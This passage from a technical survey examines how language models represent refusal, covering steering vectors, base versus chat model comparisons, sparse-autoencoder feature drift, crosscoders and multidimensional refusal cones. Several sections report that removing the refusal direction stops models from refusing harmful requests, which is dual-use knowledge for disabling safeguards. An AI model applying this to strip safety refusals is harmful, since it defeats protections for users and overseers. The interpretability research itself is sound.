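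Steerability can also change in either direction from one training stage to the next. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) measures this for honesty rather than refusal in OLMo-3-7B. The steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final chat model. In a second version trained to reason, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 in the final model.

Even a clear rotation doesn't prove that post-training built a new mechanism. Like the dissimilar vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, the new direction might act through the same later components as the old one. Tracing the connections in a base model and its chat model would show whether post-training changed only the direction or also the components that turn it into a refusal.

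## Why the comparisons of base and chat models disagree

Both views draw on the same two models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training strengthens a mechanism the base model already uses, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* counts both as cases where the base model's refusal vector fails in the chat model. The disagreement must therefore come from how the researchers tested the models and interpreted the results.

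Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two views in *Feature Drift*. They argue that post-training mostly keeps the base model's features but changes when they become active. Features here are the directions into which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes activations.

### Four differences between the studies

| Study | Test of a shared mechanism | Direction of transfer | Prompt for the base model | Chatbot text in pretraining data |
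|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Similar angle | None | Request and a newline | Not controlled |
| Kissane and colleagues | Working transfer | Chat to base | Chat template or similar labels | Unlikely in LLaMA 1, possible in the others |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | Similar angle, working transfer | Base to chat | "User:" and "Assistant:" labels (Llama) | Possible in all three models |
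| Galichin and colleagues | Same features | Base-model features to chat | Request and a newline | Possible in Gemma 2 |

Studies can disagree because they use different tests: whether vectors have a similar angle, whether a vector transfers between models, or whether the models share features. These results don't always go together. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's activations before and after SFT have a very high cosine similarity, although the base-model SAE features active in them differ considerably. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues found vectors at very different angles that acted through largely the same connections. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models share a mechanism, even when their findings are compatible.

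**The direction of transfer** probably explains most of the disagreement over Qwen and Gemma. In an unsteered model, the earlier layers produce the refusal direction and the later layers turn it into a refusal. Adding the chat model's vector to the base model tests only whether the base model's later layers can turn that vector into a refusal. Adding the base model's vector to the chat model tests whether the chat model's later layers respond to what the base model's earlier layers produce.

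Suppose the later layers of both models refuse when the second number of an activation reaches 2. On harmful requests, the base model's earlier layers usually produce (1,0), and post-training changes this to (1,2). Adding the chat model's vector then makes the base model refuse, but adding the base model's vector doesn't make the chat model refuse. In this example, both sides are partly right, because the base model already had the mechanism for refusing in its later layers, and post-training changed the earlier layers so that harmful requests trigger it.

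The two studies also differed in the strength of the vector, which only Kissane and colleagues tuned, and in the requests on which they measured refusal. The successful transfers were measured on harmful requests, about half of which the base models already refused. The failed transfers were measured on harmless requests, which the chat models almost never refused, so the vector had to change many more responses.

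When a prompt is just a request followed by a newline, little in it indicates that an assistant's reply should come next. A base model may therefore refuse less often than it would if the prompt had labels for a user and an assistant. Its difference-in-means vector would then represent refusal less strongly, and if the vector failed to transfer, the prompt could be the cause.

The date of a model's pretraining data affects how far results apply to other models, but it can't explain why two studies of the same models disagree. Galichin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's base and chat models differ much less than the Gemma and Llama pairs they tested, and attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, comparing Qwen's base and chat models misses some of what assistant training changes, because part of that training happened during pretraining.

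### Testing whether a chat model uses its base model's features

An SAE represents an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The type that Galichin and colleagues use computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step gives every feature a score, keeps the 100 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its score and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

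Suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE's dictionary contains a feature (1,0) for crime and a feature (0,1) for declining an invitation. If a request for help with a burglary gives the activation (3,0) in the base model and (3,2) in the chat model, the SAE can reconstruct both activations. The chat model has started to use the second feature on a request where the base model didn't. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift.

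If post-training had created many new features, an SAE trained only on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. Kissane and colleagues had already tested this on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). After further training on 5 million chat activations, the SAE from Mistral's base model was competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

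Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with SAEs of 65,536 features at three depths in each. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructions failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat conversations on the base model raised this share by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model. Reconstruction was about 9% worse than with SAEs trained on the chat models themselves.

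A new refusal feature could lie entirely within the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, even though the average loss over all kinds of text is only 7–9%. Refusal concerns few prompts and may account for little of the total variation.

Another explanation for the good reconstruction is that the base and chat models' activations are very similar. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text and selected the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9, typically 13–17% of them. Even on these tokens, the squared error between the SAE's reconstruction and the chat model's activation was 30–70% of the squared error between the base and chat models' activations.

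The active features also differed. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model had 100 active features, so roughly 18 to 67 were shared. Galichin and colleagues take good reconstruction with different features as confirmation of drift. But they selected tokens where the activations differed, so some difference in features was bound to appear. A small change in an activation can also push features in or out of the top 100, and they don't report how often this happens between two similar activations within one model.

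### Rebuilding the refusal direction from 64 features

The test on refusal uses Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues computed the chat model's refusal direction by difference in means, then tried to rebuild it from features of the base model's SAE. They ranked the features by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless requests, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. From each ranking they took the top 64 and found the non-negative weights that brought the sum closest to the refusal direction. They then added the rebuilt direction to the chat model on 100 harmless requests:

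| Features selected from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Induced refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | under 5% |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both selections. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat selection reduced refusal about as much as removing the original direction, while removing the one rebuilt from the base selection reduced it much less. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model refuses using features that exist in the base model but are active there on other inputs.

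A cosine of 0.51 supports only part of this claim. For a best-fitting sum of features, the squared cosine is the share of the direction that the sum captures. Here that share is 0.26, so about three quarters of the refusal direction lies outside the 64 features. The 26% captured is still far more than the roughly 3% that 64 random directions would capture in a model with 2,304 numbers per activation. The cosine also rose with the number of features (0.37 with 16, 0.44 with 32, 0.51 with 64), so a larger selection would capture more. But the full dictionary has 28 times as many features as an activation has numbers, and with enough of them a researcher could probably rebuild almost any direction, including one that post-training had created.

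A comparison with the SAE trained on the chat model would be more informative. If 64 of its features reached a cosine of 0.9, the base model's dictionary would be missing something that matters for refusal. If they also reached only about 0.5, the low cosine would come from using only 64 features, not from the base model's dictionary. Galichin and colleagues trained such SAEs for the reconstruction test but don't report using them here.

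The steering results are also hard to interpret because the two rebuilt vectors may have differed in strength. If Galichin and colleagues did not rescale the vectors after fitting them, the chat selection had 26% of the original vector's component along the refusal direction, and the base selection had only 12%. Refusal rates often rise steeply with steering strength, so this difference alone could explain the gap between 50% and under 5% refusal. Scaling the two vectors to have equal components along the refusal direction would show whether the choice of features matters apart from strength.

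The small overlap of 5 features is also hard to attribute to the model difference alone, because the two selections differ in prompt format too. Galichin and colleagues gave the chat model each request in its chat template and took activations at the last template token. They gave the base model the request without a template and took activations at the newline. In the reconstruction test, they separated the effects of text and model by running the base model on chat data, and the text had the larger effect. They could have separated the effects of format and model here by giving the base model the chat template too.

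Researchers at OpenAI caution on the company's alignment blog that the features whose activations differ most between two models aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Galichin and colleagues partly address this by steering with the selected features, but only as a group. They also don't describe what the 64 features respond to in the base model, so "repurposed" might mean that a feature for wrongdoing now also triggers refusal, or only that the chat model's new activations happen to lie near directions the base model used for something unrelated.

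### Features that seem specific to chat models

Other researchers have found features that appear to exist only in the chat model, some of them related to refusal. Most of this work uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE trained on two models at once. For each input, a feature has one activation shared by both models and two vectors, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. A feature counts as chat-only if its base-model vector has a length near zero, because it then contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the base model's activation.

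Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this criterion can fail badly. They trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that the criterion labelled chat-only, but most weren't specific to the chat model. The standard training objective penalises the length of the vectors. If a feature matters somewhat less in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base vector to zero even though the feature is present there. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and separate features for the base model.

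To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues found the factor by which a feature's chat vector must be multiplied to best explain each model's activations, then divided the base model's factor by the chat model's. If the factors are 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.9 and both models have the feature. A ratio near 0 means only the chat model has it. They then trained a second crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising length, and most of its chat-only features passed the check.

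Several of these respond to reasons for refusing. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to prejudice. It was strongly active on a hostile remark about French people and inactive on a question about building a bomb. Others respond when a user states something false or asks about the model's feelings.

To test whether such features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 features that ranked as most chat-specific in the second crosscoder. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities over the first few tokens of the reply, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. The replies were to ordinary chat requests, so this is evidence about chat behaviour in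 general rather than refusal.

These results don't necessarily refute feature drift, because according to Minder and colleagues, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that has become active in new circumstances. It can't do so because the two models have to share each feature's activation. Suppose the direction (0,1) is active in both models when a character in a story declines an invitation, but in the chat model it is also active at the prompt-end tokens after a harmful request. The crosscoder may learn a feature for the second situation. At those tokens, the base model's activation contains nothing along (0,1), so the feature's best base vector is zero and the feature looks chat-only.

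A difference SAE has the same limitation. It decomposes the chat model's activation minus the base model's activation on the same token. Galichin and colleagues cite work that used one to isolate features behind changes in behaviour such as refusal. But if the score of a feature the base model already has rises from 0 to 2, the difference is twice that feature's vector, and a new feature with the same vector and a score of 2 would produce the same difference. Both methods can show that a feature is active in the chat model and not in the base model on a given input. To find out whether the feature is new, a researcher would also have to look for its direction in the base model on other inputs.

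### A change in how the model uses what it represents

Post-training might also leave the representation of the request mostly intact and change how later tokens use it. Laubrock (2026) tested this with cross-model patching in *Represented but misread*, though on tasks other than refusal. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" was true.

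Linear probes could read the truth of nearly every negated statement from the activations of all six base models, but several of the base models answered badly. Post-training corrected the answers. On authorship, where probes also did well, it made the answers worse on average. To find where these changes take effect, Laubrock exchanged the residual stream between base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, in both directions and at selected tokens. The table gives the results for layer 16 of 32, with the exchange limited to the tokens after the text or statement. The measure is $d'$, which is 0 when the answers don't separate the two classes and negative when they rank them the wrong way round:

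| Model and task | Base | SFT | Base with SFT activations | SFT with base activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, authorship | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.42 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, authorship | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.61 | 0.04 |
| Apertus, negation | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 | −1.09 |
| OLMo 2, negation | 0.63 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 1.07 |

Copying activations at these later tokens transferred most or all of the change. Copying activations at the tokens of the text itself, at the same layer, had no effect on the authorship judgments and little or none on negation, except in the OLMo 2 base model. This difference was less clear at earlier layers. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's activations at the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so SFT had also changed how the model represents the statement.

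The change appears at later tokens from about the middle of the network, but the weights responsible for it are in earlier layers. Laubrock also built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. For authorship, the lower layers largely determined the result. In Apertus, the first 8 SFT layers were enough to destroy the base model's ability, even with 24 base layers above them. For negation, the decisive weights were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

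Laubrock then trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added authorship judgments. On unseen news texts, $d'$ reached 4.28 with correct labels, compared with 0.13 with random labels. Probes fitted at the text's tokens in either the base or the trained model worked almost as well in the other, so the training had mainly changed how the model used information it already had. Researchers could run the same experiment on refusal by replacing the authorship judgments with refusals.

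If refusal works the same way, a base model would represent harm at the tokens of the request, and post-training would change what information the model carries from there to the tokens at the end of the prompt. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only features are active mainly at template tokens, which would fit this account. But a model judging a statement gives the one-word answer the prompt asks for, while a model refusing a request does not do what the prompt asks. The results on authorship and negation do not show that post-training changes refusal in the same way.

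### Effects that neither original model has

Laubrock's hybrids also raise a problem for every method that combines two models, because a hybrid can score outside the range of the two models it came from. With the first 8 SFT layers below the base model's upper layers, Apertus scored −0.50 on authorship, worse than both the base model (0.43) and the SFT model (−0.04). With only the first SFT layer, it scored 0.73, better than both. Measured as recovered share, the first hybrid moved 198% of the way from the base to the SFT model, and the second moved 64% in the wrong direction. Of 18 hybrids per model, 6 in Apertus and 4 in OLMo 2 were reliably outside the range.

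One possible reason is that the upper layers of one version receive activations that their own lower layers would never have produced. But combining layers doesn't always disrupt the model. On factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, only 1 of 28 hybrids was reliably outside the range. Laubrock points out that this isn't a fair control, because the authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control would be a judgment that was also near chance but that post-training hadn't changed.

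When a base model refuses after receiving a chat model's vector or activations, the combination may have caused the refusal through a mechanism that neither model uses alone. A base model that already refuses about half of harmful requests is especially easy to push toward either refusing or complying. The same objection applies to the test by Minder and colleagues, in which the chat model's upper layers process altered base-model activations.

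Researchers can reduce the risk with controls. They can test harmless requests that both models answer, to see whether the combination causes refusals indiscriminately, and copy activations from an unrelated prompt, to see whether any foreign input would have the same effect. They can also copy in both directions. If the chat model's activations make the base model refuse and the base model's activations at the same place make the chat model comply, a general disturbance is a less likely explanation, since it would have to push the two models in opposite directions.

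## One direction, several directions or a distributed pattern

If adding a vector to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, such as a request for a soup recipe, then a single direction can produce refusal. This doesn't establish how many directions the model itself uses to refuse, and much of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same question.

Arditi and colleagues claim that refusal "is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace", meaning a single line through activation space. They claim that each of their 13 chat models has a direction that is sufficient for refusal when added and necessary for it when tested by removal.

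Many readers take the single-direction claim to mean that the model represents refusal along this line and nowhere else, so that every refusal depends on it. The tests can't establish that, because finding one direction that works doesn't rule out others. A weaker claim is that one direction is enough to control refusal. This requires only that adding the vector at some strength turns answers into refusals, and it could be true even if the model normally refuses by other means.

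### Two directions with a single control

A model with two numbers per activation shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the first number rises when a request is harmful, and the second rises when the model can't fulfil the request, for example because the user forgot to attach a picture. The later layers add the two numbers, and the model refuses if the sum reaches 3. A request for help with a burglary gives (3,0), the request with the missing picture gives (0,3), and a request for a soup recipe gives (0,0).

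The difference-in-means vectors for the two kinds of refusal are (3,0) and (0,3). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the model represents its reasons for refusing along two directions. Yet adding either vector on the soup request brings the sum to 3 and makes the model refuse. A researcher who tested only (3,0) would correctly report that one direction controls refusal.

Any other vector that raises the sum also works. Adding (1.5,1.5) has the same effect as adding (3,0) or (0,3), with a shorter vector (length 2.1 instead of 3). Adding (3,−3) leaves the sum unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether the model refuses. The wording of the refusal could still depend on which number is larger, with (3,0) leading to "that would be wrong" and (0,3) to "I can't see a picture".

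If the first number were held at zero, this model would stop refusing the burglary request but would still refuse the one about the picture. The direction (3,0) is therefore sufficient to make the model refuse any request, but necessary only for refusing harmful ones.

### Transfer across languages

Besides the number of models, the best evidence for a single direction comes from languages other than English. A vector that encoded English vocabulary or phrasing should fail in Thai. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and computed refusal vectors in several of them. They then added the English, German and Thai vectors to three chat models and tested them on harmful requests in all 14 languages.

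Adding any of the three vectors made the models answer fewer harmful requests across the languages, and close to none in most of them. The exception was Yoruba, in which the models already rarely refuse. Adding the English vector to Gemma-2-9B cut the share of harmful Yoruba requests it answered from 58% to 28%. Removing a vector derived from one language also affected refusal in the others. The vectors were close to parallel, and in Llama-3.1-8B they were most similar around layer 12.

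Since the prompts are translations of one another, a direction that only represented crime would also be parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a further test. They compared harmful requests that the models had refused with harmful requests that they had answered, and shifted the activations of the second group towards the first. The models then refused nearly all the requests they had previously answered. Both groups were harmful, so the shift had to involve more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

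If the direction is the same everywhere, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that activations on harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is higher when activations lie close to their own group and far from the other. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each unsteered model answered, followed by the silhouette score:

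| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

Gemma fits the explanation well, since it answers more harmful requests in exactly the languages where the separation is weaker. In the other two models, Yoruba has the second-best separation score but by far the least refusal, so the score alone doesn't predict refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba result to the harmful prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

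Transfer across languages shows that the direction is general, but not that it is the only one. If the two-number model used the same two numbers in every language, both of its vectors would transfer perfectly.

### Concept cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) train vectors to find out whether other directions also control refusal. Adding a trained vector should make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests and leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged. On 128 harmless instructions, the trained vectors induced refusal more effectively than difference-in-means vectors.

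They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets the criteria. They call such a region a concept cone and define it as

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where $b_1$ to $b_N$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. With $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither number is negative. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because a reversed vector such as (−1,0) would make refusal less likely.

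At each step, the optimiser tests the edge vectors $b_i$ and a random sample of directions between them, adjusts the edges to improve the results, and makes them perpendicular again. Wollschläger and colleagues tested the edges separately because they tend to fail first. They then drew 256 random directions from each finished cone and checked their effect on refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions were weak in the larger cones. High-dimensional cones worked better in the bigger Qwen2.5 models, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leaves more room for separate directions.

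This shows that more than one direction works. The model could still have a single refusal mechanism, because the two-number model contains a two-dimensional cone even though a single sum controls its refusals.

The weakening in larger cones would also be expected if the later layers responded to only one direction. Suppose the optimiser places the cone symmetrically around that direction. At a fixed strength, each edge of an $N$-dimensional cone then has $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the direction's effect, which is 71% in two dimensions and 45% in five. With enough dimensions, the edges would become too weak to change the reply.

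The training targets also limit the search. Wollschläger and colleagues made the target refusals by steering each model with its difference-in-means vector, so they trained every new direction to reproduce the kind of refusal that this vector causes. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Why directions at right angles can interact

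If two directions are at right angles, changing an activation along one is guaranteed to leave its component along the other unchanged only within the same layer. Suppose a later layer adds half of the first component to the second. Adding (2,0) to an activation of (0,0) gives (2,0), which the later layer turns into (2,1), so the second component rises even though the added vector had no component in that direction.

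Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained a refusal vector at right angles to the difference-in-means vector, and removing either one reduced how strongly the later layers expressed the other. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

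in every layer $l$ under study. Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ the activation when the model can't express $\mu$. In words, taking away one direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other.

The optimiser still found refusal directions when it was penalised for breaking this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, the first direction it found and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other. Wollschläger and colleagues then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of all earlier ones. They found several that influenced refusal more than random vectors did, though each new direction had a weaker effect than the one before. Removing several together had more effect than removing one, and they take this as evidence of separate mechanisms.

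The evidence supports separate representations better than it supports separate mechanisms. In the original two-number model, neither number affects the other, so the two directions are representationally independent. Their effects add, as those of the directions in Gemma do, but the model has only one way of turning the sum into a refusal. To show that two mechanisms exist, a researcher would have to trace both directions through the later layers and find that they affect the reply through different computations. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared pointed in different directions but worked through largely the same computations.

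It is also unclear how much ordinary prompts use the extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text can change how strongly a model expresses one of them, but such text looks nothing like a normal request.

### A direction for each kind of refusal

A researcher can also vary the reason for refusing, rather than search for new directions on the same prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts that a model should not simply comply with. Some are about crime or hate speech. Others leave out necessary information, ask for something a text model can't do, or treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). One set covers over-refusal. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones.

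In Gemma-2-9B, the vectors formed two groups, one for safety and content policy, the other for missing capability or information. The crime and hate-speech vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the vectors for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles (−0.06). Vectors from different samples of the same set usually had similarities above 0.95, so chance variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences.

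Typical cosine similarities between sets were 0.4 to 0.6, which doesn't necessarily indicate substantial overlap. All the sets except over-refusal shared a pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from two others makes the results more alike. For example, if the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two differences from the harmless average meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common.

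The researchers steered Gemma with each vector, rescaled to length 1, on 100 prompts that call for refusal and 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of each that the model refused, with the harmless prompts second:

| Source of the vector | Cosine with crime vector | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
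| Professional advice | 0.80 | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

None of the five vectors controls refusal of harmful requests alone, and the angles between them partly explain why some need more strength than others. Steering along the incomplete-requests vector at a strength of 60 moves an activation by 24 along the crime vector and makes Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, which is between the crime vector's own results at strengths of 10 and 30. The vector for treating the model as a person moves an activation about as far along the crime vector and produces 66% refusals, at the top of that range. The advice vector doesn't fit this pattern, because at a strength of 30 it also moves the activation by 24 but produces 82% refusals. The shared control is therefore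 probably close to the crime vector but not identical to it.

The percentages need some caution because the test set's labels seem not to match the models' actual behaviour. The set is meant to make an unsteered model refuse half of the prompts of each kind, yet weak steering appears to bring over-refusal in Gemma down to between 20% and 29%. In the corresponding Llama results, the rates at a steering strength of 0 are 44% and 26%. The mismatch matters less for comparing one vector with another.

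The vectors more clearly change the reason Gemma gives for refusing. When steered with the vector for treating the model as a person, Gemma justified all of its refusals by its own limitations, even on 25 harmful prompts. With the incomplete-requests vector, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its replies. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B and an older Qwen model.

These differences could be due to the prompts' topics, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite the prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. One of six such tests had a large effect. The vector from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two tests had no effect in the intended direction, and three raised safety-based refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33. The researchers conclude that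 the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one test clearly supports this.

Removal tests show that a single direction does not account for all refusals. After the safety direction was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined many incomplete or impossible ones, as the two-number model predicts.

### Refusal as a sum of features

Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still combine the same features. For example, if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two features of equal length at right angles, $3f_1+f_2$ and $f_1+3f_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If $f_1$ or $f_2$ promotes refusal, steering with either sum will promote it too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* explains the similar effects of its 11 vectors in this way.

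For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless ones that the model answered. In the middle layer they examined, 893 features were in the top 1,000 of all 11 rankings. They describe these features as a shared core, alongside a tail of others specific to certain topics or styles.

An overlap this large couldn't arise from random rankings, but it may still exaggerate the core. An SAE activates only a small fraction of its features at any token, so many features may have made the top 1,000 with scores near zero. Agreement about those would mean little. The steering tests are stronger evidence. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the vectors of just ten top features, and adding that average raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. Random features had a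 much weaker effect.

The meaning of the shared features is uncertain. The researchers had a language model label them from the prompts that activated them most, and the labels depended on the dataset. One feature was labeled as harmful public communications in the combined data and as requests for unsupported media in another dataset. It may represent something more general, such as a request that the chat model is about to decline, or it may mix several meanings.

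*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* finds a much smaller core of shared features. Its method takes the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, estimates how much each affects the first token of the reply, and keeps the 20 with the largest effects. When the researchers applied it to seven categories of harmful request, seven features appeared in every category in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B. Even within a single category, these shared features influenced refusal more than the features specific to that category.

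The specific features seem to represent particular harms and to act on refusal through the shared ones. When the researchers suppressed the specific features, the shared features' activity at the prompt-end tokens fell by about half, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random sets a hundred times larger. Many separate reasons therefore seem to act through a few shared features, which resembles the sum in the two-number model. But the method considers only features close to the refusal direction, so it breaks that direction into parts and couldn't have found a second route that bypasses it. The researchers acknowledge that restricting the search may not be ideal.

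The counts of 893 and 7 features are compatible because the first comes from a cutoff of 1,000 features and the second from a cutoff of 20. Both are also compatible with a single refusal direction, since any direction is a sum of features. The number of features in that sum depends on the dictionary and on how large a contribution the researcher is willing to ignore. Galichin and colleagues needed 64 features to capture about a quarter of one refusal direction.

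### How many dimensions are needed for control

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examines how many directions are needed to steer a behaviour, rather than how many work. It considers the subspace made up of all weighted sums of $k$ directions, and calls a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as $k$ rises to $t$ and then levels off. The improvement must appear both when inducing the behaviour by adding a vector from the subspace and when suppressing it by removing the subspace. A reply counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

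The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three and five dimensions. They started from 200 differences between activations on paired texts and extracted directions by three methods:

- **K-means** sorts the differences into $k$ clusters and takes the cluster averages, so with one cluster it gives the usual difference in means.
- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** finds the directions along which the differences are largest.
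- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** first subtracts the average difference and then finds the directions along which the rest varies most.

For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough. A single direction induced refusal of harmless requests almost as well as five did, and one was also enough in the removal test. PCA, K-means and SVD all worked in Qwen, and the last two also worked in Llama. The researchers infer that several distinct directions give similar control, in agreement with Wollschläger and colleagues. The best evidence for this is that PCA worked in Qwen, because SVD and the difference in means may have found the same direction. Those two methods give nearly the same result whenever the 200 differences mostly agree.

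The result was very different for what the study calls refusal in general contexts. The researchers used their contrast between refusing and helpful replies to harmless questions, taken at the last token, but even five dimensions didn't give reliable control. In Llama, inducing refusal with K-means largely stopped improving after three dimensions, but removing the subspace had little effect. In Qwen, removing it also made the replies incoherent. The subspace from harmful requests couldn't be used instead, because it barely affected refusals that the prompt had explicitly ordered.

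The study concludes that general refusal has a richer geometry, but the failure has other possible explanations. The activations come from finished refusals, which may be the wrong source, and adding more directions from the wrong source wouldn't help. Some of the tests also used an instruction to refuse every request, which the model can attend to at every token, so they may measure instruction-following as much as refusal. The finding also covers only the five-dimensional subspaces that these three methods produced, and a better method might find a smaller one that works.

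### Which claims are compatible

The results above, including the cones and the 11 different vectors, are compatible with the claim that one direction can control refusal. A single control that responds to many directions would produce all of these results. The claim that only one direction works is false, but Arditi and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. Their claim that the direction is necessary for refusal holds for the harmful requests on which they tested it, but doesn't extend to requests that a model declines because they are incomplete or impossible.

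Refusal may have a single control or, as Wollschläger and colleagues propose, several independent mechanisms. Steering alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because many vectors would induce refusal under either account. If there is a single control, the vectors' effects should converge on the same components after entering the residual stream, whereas with independent mechanisms they should reach the reply separately.

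## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model that refuses to help with a burglary has presumably recognised that the request is harmful and then decided to decline it. The usual refusal direction may mix these two steps, but several researchers think that the model represents them separately. If so, a model might refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or answer one that it represents as harmful.

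### Harm at the request, refusal at the prompt end

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* looks for representations of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens of the same prompt in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2-7B. It compares the last token of the request with the last of the prompt-end tokens, because the models refused fewer harmful requests without the prompt-end tokens. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

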